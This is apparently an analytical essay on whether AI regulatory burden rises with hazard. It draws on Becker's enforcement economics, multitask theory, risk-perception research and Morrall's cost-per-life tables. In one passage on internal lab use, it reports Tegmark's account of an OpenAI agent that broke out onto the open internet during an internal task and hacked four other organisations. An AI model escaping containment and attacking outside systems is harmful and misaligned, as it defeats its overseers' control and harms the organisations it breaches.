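# Does AI Regulation Track Hazard? Measuring Regulatory Burden Across Sectors and Jurisdictions

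## What it means for regulatory burden to follow hazard

Risk-based regulation places stricter rules on activities that can do more harm. Governments have regulated food, aviation and medicine this way for decades, and lawmakers now describe their laws on artificial intelligence in the same terms. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sorts AI systems into tiers and attaches heavier duties to the higher ones. Testing whether the burden of such rules actually rises with hazard requires a measure of how much the rules demand and a measure of how dangerous the activity is, and neither has a standard unit.

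### The sandwich comparison

The best-known answer to whether AI regulation tracks hazard is that AI is less regulated than a sandwich shop. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, makes this comparison in a Democracy Now! interview, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. He imagines opening a sandwich shop in New York, where a health inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen and forbids him to sell anything. Tegmark then offers to release an AI girlfriend for eleven-year-olds and an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists instead, and the inspector has to admit that both are legal.

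In Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024), Microsoft president Brad Smith asks whether the most powerful technology in the world shouldn't have at least as much regulation as a carton of milk. By October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026), he had added washing machines to the comparison. Oliver Ritchie writes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Britain has stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models.

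The claim that AI is less heavily regulated than another sector could mean that fewer written rules apply to it, that complying with them costs companies less, that inspections are less frequent, or that penalties are weaker. Some of these can be true while others are false, so each has to be measured separately. Rules can be measured by counting the binding words in statutes, and compliance costs from company accounts and staff time. Measuring inspections and penalties requires the regulator's own records.

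Tegmark's story is mostly about the narrower question of permission. In a late-2025 debate, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he told Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, that America had no binding rules on AI. Ball answered that there were "tons". Tegmark then restated his point, saying that no rule stops a company from launching a model, although the company may be liable afterwards. A new drug, by contrast, generally needs approval first.

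The claim that AI is unregulated is wrong. CLEAR's *US attorneys general* reports a joint statement in which state attorneys general warn companies that consumer protection, privacy, civil rights and competition law already apply to AI, and the Cato Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* argues the same about laws against fraud and discrimination. The narrower claim that few rules constrain AI in advance holds up better, since most of that law is enforced only after somebody has broken it or suffered harm.

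Smith's own remarks show how much the meanings can differ. Three months before his remark about washing machines, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's Brad Smith* (2026), he complained that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Both remarks can be true. For example, Ritchie describes how the US government blocked non-Americans from using Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, after its release. An order like that may cost a company a great deal, but a count of published rules would not include it.

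### Hazard, exposure and risk

Hazard is the capacity of an activity to cause harm before anyone takes precautions. A chemical plant that stores chlorine has a larger hazard than a food stall that sells chicken. Catastrophic potential is the size of the worst plausible harm, such as hundreds of deaths at the plant or perhaps a few dozen sick customers at the stall. Exposure is how many people the hazard can reach, and how often. Moving the plant to a desert reduces its exposure but not its hazard. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm given the actual exposure and precautions.

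Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose the stall sells 90,000 meals a year and one in 30,000 makes the customer ill, an average of three illnesses a year. Suppose also that a chlorine release would kill 500 people, and that valves, alarms and trained staff keep the chance of a release to 1 in 100,000 a year. The expected toll is then 0.005 deaths a year, and the neighbours will probably never see an accident. If removing the precautions raised the chance to 1 in 100, the expected toll would be five deaths a year.

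A chlorine plant looks safe partly because of its rules. A researcher who compared regulatory burden with observed harm would find heavy regulation on a plant that seems harmless and light regulation on a food stall that makes people ill, and might wrongly conclude that regulators should reverse the two. Comparing burden with hazard avoids this mistake because hazard excludes the effect of precautions. But hazard is harder to observe, since almost no chlorine plant runs without safety valves. The worst harms people fear from AI have not happened, so estimates of its hazard rely on tests of what models can do and on expert judgement.

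The AI Act has its own version of these terms. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, read the 2023 draft as resting on a simple ratio:

risk = hazard ÷ safeguards

On this reading, the law should intervene in proportion to the hazard that remains after safeguards, rather than the raw hazard. A plant whose owner has already fitted every safety valve would face little further regulation, however much chlorine it holds.

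Novelli and colleagues think the draft applied even this too crudely, because it assigned systems to tiers by broad field of use, such as education or employment. The rules could then be too strict for a trivial tool in a listed field and too soft for a dangerous tool elsewhere. They propose borrowing from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which treats risk as the interaction of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and people's responses. Vulnerability here means how badly the people exposed would suffer, so the same chatbot might belong in one tier for adults and another for children.

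### Intensity, burden and enforcement

Regulatory intensity, or stringency, is how much a body of rules demands of those it covers. Regulatory burden is what complying costs them in money, staff time and delay. The two often diverge. A one-sentence order to move a plant's tank away from houses can cost more to follow than a hundred sentences on hand-washing. Suppliers also pass some of their burden on to their customers. Ball points out in the debate that an aircraft maker must buy engines from suppliers who themselves meet standards, including standards for how they manage risk internally, so part of the cost reaches the aircraft maker in the price of parts.

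Voluntary spending does not count as burden. Tegmark guesses that leading AI companies put about 1% of their budgets into safety, far less than drug companies spend on trials. That may be a fair comparison of effort but not of burden, because drug companies must run trials to sell their drugs, while much of AI companies' safety work is voluntary.

Officials enforce rules by inspecting, investigating and penalising. The strength of enforcement depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the fine. If the stall risks a €1,000 fine and an inspector would notice a breach half the time, the expected penalty is €500. If the plant risks a €1 million fine but the chance of detection is 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty is €100. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, has a section on this trade-off between certain and severe penalties, and lists enforcement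 feasibility among the factors that shape the design of AI rules.

Colorado's draft rules on automated decisions illustrate why a rule's text, enforcement and cost need to be measured separately. The draft keeps a start date of 1 January 2027, but the attorney general's cover letter says that enforcement will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and that the state has not quantified the cost of compliance. The Chamber wants a delay, so it has an incentive to stress these gaps. Still, a researcher rating Colorado's strictness would have the full draft text, a statement of enforcement priorities and no official estimate of burden.

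### Three senses of tracking

Tracking is the degree to which intensity or burden rises with hazard. The word covers three different standards. Suppose the plant is 1,000 times as hazardous as the stall on some agreed scale, and the stall spends €2,000 a year on compliance.

The weakest standard requires only that the more hazardous activity carry the heavier burden. If a plant is 1,000 times as hazardous as an activity that spends €2,000 on compliance, the plant meets this standard by spending €2,001. Under a proportional standard, it would have to spend €2 million.

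Equal cost per unit of harm avoided instead compares the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents. A €100 thermometer at the stall that prevents a thousandth of a death costs €100,000 per death avoided. A €200,000 gas sensor at the plant that prevents two deaths also costs €100,000 per death avoided. A second containment wall that costs €30 million and prevents half a death costs €60 million per death avoided. A regulator who follows this standard requires the thermometer and the sensor but not the wall, however frightening chlorine is. A very hazardous activity can therefore correctly have light rules if it is cheap to make safe. British safety law has a related principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On the usual reading, which Novelli and colleagues adopt, a company must keep reducing risk until the extra sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

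Tegmark's complaint is about ordering: an activity with a greater hazard sits below one with a smaller hazard. Ordering is also the standard that data on AI can most easily test, because it needs no common scale for hazard and burden. It needs only two ranked lists, and the usual way to compare them is a rank correlation. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The result runs from 1 for identical orderings, through values near 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Here are five businesses in an imaginary town, with rank 1 for the greatest hazard and for the most inspections.

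| Business | Hazard rank | Inspection rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine plant | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Petrol station | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Sandwich shop | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hair salon | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bookshop | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. With five items the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Inspections follow hazard fairly well in this town, even though the sandwich shop gets the most inspectors.

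If we rank the same businesses by fines paid, the sandwich shop comes first, followed by the salon, the petrol station and the bookshop. The plant, which employs a full-time compliance officer, paid nothing and comes last. The squared differences now add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Changing the measure of burden reverses the conclusion, even though the businesses and their hazards are the same.

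A high ρ on a short list is weak evidence that two orderings are related. Of the 120 ways to order five items, 14 give a ρ of 0.7 or more against any fixed ordering, so a random ordering would score that high about 12% of the time. The formula above also assumes that no two items share a rank, but a law with four tiers leaves hundreds of AI uses tied. Analysts then give tied items their average rank and compute an ordinary correlation on the ranks. This works, but a list with many ties carries less information than its length suggests.

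### The AI rules in question

The EU's AI Act bans some uses, places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves the rest to voluntary codes. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, the Act's most demanding tier, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

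US states have moved first on regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, and its attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

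Other state rules cover automated decisions, in which software helps decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 but never implemented it. Its replacement, SB 26-189, dates from 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The new law is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's regulations on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

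South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and energy. China has no single AI statute and regulates particular services through separate rules, including registration for public chatbots and labels on AI-generated content. Outsiders disagree about how strict China's rules are. Democracy Now! aired a clip of President Trump saying that China has "virtually no controls", and minutes later Tegmark said on the programme that Beijing has cracked down harder on its companies than Washington has, most recently on AI companions.

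### Two rival explanations

One hypothesis is that obligations follow catastrophic potential, with heavier rules where the worst plausible harm is larger. The other is that they follow visibility and enforceability, with more rules where the public and the press notice a harm and where a regulator can easily detect and prove a breach.

A single law can fit both the catastrophic-potential and enforceability accounts. New York's RAISE Act targets catastrophic risk, which it defines in terms of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). That target supports the catastrophic-potential account. The duties the page describes seem to fit enforceability better, because an official can check from a desk whether a company has registered, published the required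 documents and reported incidents by the deadline. The law's trigger is also easy to check, since it combines computing power and revenue, figures that a company already has on file.

Ball's change of mind is a small piece of evidence for catastrophic potential. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on extreme harms from AI, because he doubted that then-current models were heading towards such capabilities. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and performance in biology and hacking jumped. He later supported SB 53, though he says that bill was also better tailored.

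The useful cases are those where the two hypotheses predict different rules. An unlabelled AI picture is easy to notice, easy to rule on and usually does little harm. An unreleased model used inside a laboratory may be far more dangerous and almost invisible. Tegmark describes an OpenAI agent that spent four and a half days on an internal task, broke out onto the open internet and hacked into four other organisations. If obligations follow catastrophic potential, we should expect heavier duties on internal use of such systems than on labelling. If they follow visibility, we should expect labelling rules first, and rules on internal use only after an incident makes the news.

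The timing of new rules can also help test whether burden follows hazard. Ritchie's policy argument for a British regulator is about hazard, since some dangers come from the models themselves and only developers can reduce them. The political argument is about visibility. Ritchie predicts that every year until 2029 will bring an AI incident more salient to the public than the one around Mythos, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws, and that Labour can either act before something serious goes wrong or wait until events force it to. Rules that follow test results few voters have heard of would favour the hazard account, while rules that arrive in the months after a scandal, whatever its size, would favour the visibility account.

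## Why rules might follow hazard, visibility or ease of enforcement

To tell whether real rules stray from hazard, we need to compare them with the rules a regulator would write if it cared only about preventing harm at a reasonable cost. Such a regulator would often regulate dangerous activities lightly, so the sandwich comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The burden that minimises total cost

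Suppose an activity would cause H million dollars of expected harm a year without rules, and a regulator can make the industry spend b million dollars a year on compliance. Each extra million removes the same fraction of whatever harm remains, and a number k sets the size of that fraction. When k is 1, the first million removes 63% of the harm, the second removes 63% of the rest, and so on. When k is 0.1, each million removes about 10%. The regulator looks for the burden that makes remaining harm plus compliance cost as small as possible:

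total = H·exp(−k·b) + b

One more dollar of compliance is worth requiring as long as it prevents more than a dollar of harm. At burden b, the next dollar prevents k·H·exp(−k·b) dollars of harm, so the regulator stops where that equals 1:

k·H·exp(−k·b) = 1, which gives b = ln(kH) ÷ k

If kH is 1 or less, even the first dollar of burden prevents at most a dollar of harm, so the best burden is zero. The table gives the best burden, in millions of dollars, for a smaller and a larger hazard.

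| k | Harm that each $1 million removes | Best burden, H = 100 | Best burden, H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 23 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0 | 461 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0 | 2,303 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |

With k at 1, a hundredfold increase in harm, from 100 to 10,000, only doubles the best burden, from 4.6 to 9.2. Burden per dollar of harm falls from 4.6 cents to less than a tenth of a cent, so unequal burden per unit of hazard does not by itself prove a mistake. Even a reversed ordering may be correct, since the best burden is 23 for a hazard of 100 with k at 0.1 but only 9.2 for a hazard of 10,000 with k at 1. A fair test checks whether burden rises with hazard among activities that are about equally easy to make safe.

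The zero in the bottom right corner means that no compliance spending is worthwhile. It doesn't mean that the activity should go ahead, because the formula leaves out the activity's benefits. If those are smaller than the harm and nothing makes the activity safer, the sensible rule is a ban.

Nobody has a good estimate of k for advanced AI, and this may matter more than the better-known disagreement about H. Because the best burden grows with the logarithm of H, overestimating harm tenfold adds only 2.3 to it when k is 1. But if harm is 10,000 and a regulator believes that k is 1 when it is really 0.1, the regulator will impose a burden of 9.2 where 69 would be right. Two people who agree about how dangerous a model is can therefore want very different laws because they disagree about whether testing and security measures are effective.

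H also differs somewhat from hazard because it includes exposure and accounts for precautions that companies would take anyway to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits.

### Rare disasters and permanent losses

H is an average over good and bad years, and for some activities nearly all of it comes from the bad ones. A technology that does $1 million of damage in 99 years out of 100 and $1 trillion in the other has an expected harm of about $10 billion a year, or H = 10,000. A ten-year record has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, and a regulator relying on a disaster-free record would estimate H at 1. With k = 1, the formula would then give a burden of zero instead of 9.2.

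Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In some theoretical distributions, the tail is so heavy that the average is infinite, and the formula gives no answer unless someone caps the worst case. For AI, that cap is one of the main points in dispute.

The possibility of permanent harm is another reason for stricter rules. The formula assumes that society can recover from harm, but extinction is permanent, and a developer cannot recall a model once strangers have downloaded it. When a regulator expects to learn more later, a precaution that keeps options open has value beyond the harm it prevents in the meantime. Compliance costs can be permanent too, since a firm that closes may never reopen, so irreversibility does not always favour stricter rules. The case for them is clearest when the harm could not be reversed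 but a legislature could later relax the rule.

### The chance of getting caught

Rules change behaviour only if people expect consequences. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treats law-breaking as an ordinary economic choice. People offend when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time, given the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. The best policy minimises the sum of the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them, so the best number of offences is usually not zero. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey the literature on this problem for regulators, inspectors and tax auditors as well as police.

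Two of Becker's results help separate hazard from enforceability. If an offence does more damage, the state should raise both the chance of conviction and the punishment. If an offence is harder to detect, the state should accept a lower chance of conviction and partly compensate with a harsher punishment.

Becker compared these results with American figures for seven serious crimes in 1960. Courts found somebody guilty in about 58% of known murders, and murderers served an average of 121 months in state prisons before their first release. For car theft the figures were about 14% and 21 months. Violent crimes are often easier to solve because a victim or witness can identify the offender, but Becker argues that this does not explain the whole pattern. If it did, crimes that were easier to solve would have brought shorter sentences, but they brought longer ones. Becker admits that the conviction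 rates contain large errors, but the same reasoning applies to regulation.

If AI enforcement follows hazard, both inspections and penalties should rise with hazard. If it follows ease of detection, regulators should act often against visible breaches, with modest fines, and rarely against hidden ones, with the threat of very large fines. Anyone who looked only at maximum fines could therefore mistake a law that officials can barely enforce for one aimed at the most serious hazards.

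Fines can make up for weak detection only to a point. If an offence earns a company $1 billion and the company expects to be caught once in 10,000 times, the fine would have to reach $10 trillion to remove the expected profit, which is more than any company could pay. For the most dangerous hidden activities, a regulator has to improve detection or require precautions in advance.

### Work that inspectors can count

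Officials also respond to incentives. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks. In its leading example, a school pays for higher test scores, and the teacher may respond by drilling pupils in the basic skills that the tests cover and neglecting curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A bigger bonus makes this worse because the teacher's attention is limited. When an important task is very hard to measure, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employer can measure the other tasks well.

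Suppose an AI inspector can check whether AI pictures carry labels in four hours and finds a breach half the time, while a review of how a laboratory secures its most capable model takes 800 hours and finds at most one breach. In a year of 1,600 working hours, the inspector could report 200 breaches from label checks or at most two from security reviews. If managers judge inspectors by the number of breaches they report, inspectors will favor label checks. Companies have a similar incentive, because a compliance department can more easily prove that it published a document by the deadline than that its engineers thought hard about whether to release a model.

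A well-known example from older industries is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. A Cato Institute article, written when OSHA covered some 5 million worksites, reports that its inspectors made more than half their visits to small firms, which accounted for less than a fifth of serious injuries. Inspectors also had strong incentives to cite many violations to show they were doing a good job. By 2015, OSHA had cited some 9 million violations in 44 years but had issued only 36 health standards, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Unequal Risk* (2015).

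This fits the multitask theory, but other explanations fit too. Most workplaces are small, so an inspector who picked worksites at random would also visit mainly small firms. Health standards can also be slow because industries fight them in court, whatever inspectors prefer.

If the multitask theory is right, enforcement should concentrate on breaches that officials can count, and more so once legislators start demanding statistics. If enforcement followed hazard alone, a change in reporting requirements would not shift it. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and the other tasks in a separate job with weak rewards. An agency that took this advice would have one team for labels and filings and another for laboratories, and nobody would judge the laboratory team by its case count.

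### Who pays and who benefits

In the late 1970s, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sent students to see how government agencies set and enforced standards, as Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* recounts. He wanted to test economic theories of regulation, especially "capture" theory, which holds that regulated industries end up controlling their regulators. Wilson thought these theories were misguided, and in 1980 he published an alternative that starts from how a policy distributes costs and benefits.

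| | A small group benefits | The wider public benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **A small group pays** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **The wider public pays** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

A small group with a lot at stake will organise and lobby, but members of a large group who each stand to gain or lose a little mostly won't. Under the typology in Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), river and harbour works are a typical case of client politics, and closing loopholes is typical of entrepreneurial politics.

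Safety rules for frontier models look like entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of developers bear the cost and everybody else gains a little safety. Such laws have trouble passing until a politician or campaigner champions them, often with the help of a scandal. Afterwards the public loses interest while the companies keep paying attention, so we should expect delays and amendments that mostly favour the companies. If rules followed hazard, they would not weaken merely because attention had moved elsewhere.

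Colorado's replacement of its 2024 AI act with a narrower one fits this account, since the businesses that would have borne the costs were better organised than the job applicants and borrowers who would have benefited. But lawmakers may also have concluded that the original duties would cost a lot and prevent little, which would mean they lowered their estimate of k in the formula above. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing whether the new act dropped the least useful duties or the most expensive ones.

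Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) asks whether an agency's managers can observe what their staff do and what results they achieve. OSHA managers know how many factories an inspector visited but rarely how many illnesses the visits prevented. Agencies that can observe the work but not its results tend to manage by procedure. OSHA's work also favours safety over health, because an inspector can see a missing guardrail and knows what it might cause, whereas a chemical may cause cancer decades later.

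An AI office that receives safety reports would be in much the same position, because it can count the reports but not the disasters they prevented. On Wilson's account, its staff would come to define their job as making sure that reports arrive complete and on time, even if they had all joined to prevent catastrophe.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Public fear also affects rules, and it can rank hazards differently from experts. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reviews research on how people judge hazardous activities and technologies. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, account for much of how laypeople rate them. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, fatal and capable of killing many people at once, and unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League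 of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts, whose judgements followed annual deaths more closely, ranked it twentieth.

If politicians respond to this kind of fear, we should expect strict rules for dreaded and novel hazards and lax rules for familiar ones, even where the familiar ones kill more people. In AI, an engineered pandemic would get more attention than a hospital program that gets doses slightly wrong every day.

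Dread is hard to separate from hazard because it partly measures catastrophic potential. A model that could help somebody build a biological weapon scores high on both, so either public dread or a sober estimate of hazard could explain heavy rules on such models. Frontier AI is therefore a poor place to test which explanation is right. Better evidence would come from comparing AI products that frighten people but can do little damage with products that cause little fear but can do a lot of damage. If the frightening products have the heavier rules, after allowing for how easily each can be made safe, dread is the better explanation.

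Dread also differs from visibility. People can be very frightened of a secret weapons project they have never seen, yet they see spam every day and hardly dread it. If rules follow visibility, spam should be regulated more heavily than the weapons project.

### Scares that feed on themselves

People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, combine this heuristic with social pressure to explain how a scare can grow until it changes the law.

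A striking event usually starts the process. Some people express alarm, and others who know little about the subject take that alarm as evidence, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Some people with doubts keep quiet because they don't want to look callous or foolish, which produces a reputational cascade. With fewer doubters speaking up, the danger seems more plausible and more people talk about it, which makes examples even easier to recall. Legislators, agencies and courts then respond to what appears to be a settled public view.

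Activists, companies and officials can start such cascades on purpose. Environmental groups publicise apparent disasters to win tighter regulation, and corporations publicise enormous damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein's examples of costly errors include Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood beside buried chemical waste, and Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. They don't think every such campaign is harmful, since some draw attention to serious problems that the public had long ignored. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) sets out a broader framework for explaining why risks that experts rate as minor can provoke strong public reactions.

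If cascades drive AI law, new rules should arrive in bursts after publicised incidents and address the type of harm in the headlines. But a calm regulator should also respond to an incident, because it is evidence about the hazard. Suppose the regulator thinks a disaster is equally likely to happen either once in 100 years or once in 1,000 years, an average chance of 0.55% a year. After one disaster, the 1-in-100 estimate is ten times as likely as the 1-in-1,000 estimate, and the average rises to about 0.92%, so expected harm grows by two-thirds. With k at 1, this adds about half a million dollars to the best burden in the formula. A law that multiplied the burden after a single incident would need another justification, such as proof that the old estimate was badly wrong.

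Comparing countries is another way to test whether rules follow hazard or availability. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, argues that availability helps to explain why nations fear different risks. Companies sell many of the same AI models across much of the world, so those models pose roughly the same hazard in Seoul as in Sacramento. If rules follow hazard, they should be similar across countries, but if they follow availability, each government should be strictest about whatever went wrong at home. Differences between laws are only suggestive, because countries also differ in wealth, values and the skill of their officials. A match between each country's scandals and its rules would be stronger evidence.

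### The case for starting with enforceable rules

There is a good argument for first regulating what officials can check. In the formula, k depends on both whether the precaution works and whether companies obey, so a rule that nobody can check may have a k close to zero, however dangerous the activity.

Suppose again that H is 10,000, and compare two rules that would each cost the industry $5 million a year if everyone complied. The first requires strong internal safeguards with k at 1, but officials can't see inside the companies, and only companies responsible for a fifth of the harm comply. The remaining harm is about 8,000. The second requires a weaker precaution with k at 0.3, but officials can check it easily and everyone complies. The remaining harm is about 2,200. A regulator who can adopt only one rule should choose the second. Becker similarly found that the state should spend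 less on pursuing offences that are expensive to detect.

Rules that are easy to enforce can also make harder ones possible. Registration gives officials the names of the companies they need to watch, and incident reports may reveal which precautions fail. An agency that begins with these can hire engineers and learn what to look for before it judges a company's safety work. New York's RAISE Act, which requires registration, published documents and incident reports, could be the first stage of such a plan.

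Paperwork rules could equally be the last stage of regulation. Paperwork that is easy to check may prevent very little harm, and officials who spend years on filings may never build the skills for anything else. OSHA issued 36 health standards in 44 years, which suggests that a first stage can last for decades. The argument that paperwork is a first stage is weakest for the AI hazards that worry people most, because a permanent catastrophe might come before the second stage.

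Following a regulator over several years can show whether it began with easy rules as a first step or simply prefers easy work. If the easy rules were a first step, duties, budgets and technical staff should shift towards more dangerous and less visible activities. If the regulator prefers easy work, its case count will grow while the subjects of its cases stay the same. Researchers can check this in AI enforcement records and in the history of older sectors, where scholars have tested three rival explanations on British risk regimes.

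## Older industries: rules compared with deaths and costs

There are good long-term records of deaths from cars, factories and chemical plants, so researchers can estimate how many deaths a rule in these industries prevents and the cost per death prevented. Nobody can yet do this for AI. The cost per death prevented varies between rules by factors of thousands. Many economists take that spread as proof that American regulators set their priorities badly, while their critics attribute much of it to the economists' methods.

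### What it costs to prevent a death

John Morrall, an economist at the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal rules for the White House, wanted a standard for judging new proposals. In *A Review of the Record*, Morrall (1986) collected 44 final, proposed and rejected rules with reasonably complete estimates of costs and deaths prevented. He subtracted side benefits such as avoided property damage from the cost, and counted 50 hospital stays or two permanent disabilities as one death. Where an agency seemed too optimistic, he cut its estimate, often assuming that a safety rule would prevent about half the accidents it addressed instead of all of them. He discounted future costs and deaths by 10% a year, so a death prevented next year counts for about nine-tenths of a death prevented now.

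These are some of the final rules in Morrall's table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, with costs in 1984 dollars.

| Rule | Yearly risk of death before the rule, per million people exposed | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering columns (1967) | 77 | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Aircraft cabin fire protection (1985) | 0.065 | 15 | $200,000 |
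| Airbags or automatic seat belts (1984) | 91 | 1,850 | $300,000 |
| Asbestos in workplaces (1972) | 390 | 396 | $7.4 million |
| Arsenic in workplaces (1978) | 1,800 | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
| Hormone DES in cattle feed (1979) | 0.31 | 68 | $132 million |

The 26 final rules were supposed to prevent 5,381 deaths a year, three-quarters of them through four rules on car design. To decide which rules were worth their cost, Morrall looked at what people accept in return for taking risks, such as higher pay for dangerous jobs. Estimates of the value of preventing one death, taken from 16 studies of such choices, ranged from $400,000 to $9.7 million. About half of the final rules seemed worthwhile on that basis, but ten cost $19 million or more per death prevented.

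Across the 26 final rules in Morrall's figures, the rank correlation between the risk that exposed people faced beforehand and the cost per death prevented is about 0.5. Agencies tended to require more spending per death prevented where each exposed person was in greater danger. The rank correlation between deaths prevented and cost per death is about −0.4, partly because a rule that prevents many deaths divides its cost among more of them. A regulator who wanted to protect every individual from a high risk might produce this pattern, but one who wanted to save as many people as possible with a fixed sum would not.

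Much of the positive correlation comes from cancer rules, which tend to cover small groups of workers or nearby residents at high risk. The median cost per death prevented was $37.6 million for final and proposed cancer rules and $500,000 for safety rules. OSHA's most expensive safety rule cost less per death prevented than its cheapest cancer rule. Morrall calculated that $1 billion would save 2,000 lives through OSHA's safety rules or 27 through its cancer rules.

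He blamed the difference largely on Congress. Safety statutes typically require "reasonable" or "practicable" protection, while health statutes require nearly absolute protection. On this account, an agency that imposed a rule costing $90 million per life saved may have been following the law.

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) extended the comparison beyond federal rules. It gathered published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent early death in the United States, from vaccinations to airplane safety and limits on benzene, and adjusted the estimates to common definitions. It measured net cost per year of life saved, which gives more weight to saving a child than to saving a 75-year-old. The median for all 587 was $42,000 in 1993 dollars. The medians by type of intervention, and for the regulations of five federal agencies, were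 as follows.

| Group | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2.8 million |
| Federal Aviation Administration | $23,000 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | $68,000 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $78,000 |
| OSHA | $88,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $7.6 million |

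Tengs and John Graham later studied 185 of these measures and estimated that the country could save another 60,200 people a year by moving the same money to the cheapest ways of saving lives. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder", and politicians who wanted to cut regulation repeated the figure for years.

### The dispute over the tables

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, challenged Morrall's list rule by rule in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998). *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (Donohue 1999) summarises how her analysis reduced the number of bad rules from Morrall's 22 of 44 to 11, and then to two. Heinzerling reached 11 by arguing that Morrall had chosen an unrepresentative sample, used estimates less favourable than the agencies' own and included rules that the government had dropped because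 they cost too much. She reached two by also not discounting future lives.

Discounting greatly raises the estimated cost per death prevented by cancer rules because many cancers appear decades after exposure. At 10% a year, a death prevented 30 years from now counts for about one-seventeenth of a death prevented today, which makes the cost per death 17 times higher. If every cancer rule in Morrall's sample involved a 30-year delay, removing the discount would cut the median cost per death prevented from $37.6 million to about $2.2 million, still more than four times the median for safety rules. Discounting at 3% would put it at about $5 million, or ten times the safety median.

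Heinzerling objects to discounting future deaths because lives, unlike money, can't be invested to earn interest, and someone who dies of cancer in 30 years still loses a whole life. The usual argument for discounting is that money left invested now could save more lives later, so without a discount it would always be better to wait. Heinzerling answers that cleaning up later can't prevent cancers caused by exposure happening today. Donohue thinks that a 10% discount rate may well be too high but that zero is no better, and that Heinzerling exaggerates the merits of regulation as much as Morrall exaggerates its faults.

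In *Saving Lives*, Morrall (2003) replied that most of the specific criticism rested on misrepresentations and mistakes, and extended the list to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001. Rules against accidents and heart disease were still better value than rules against cancer.

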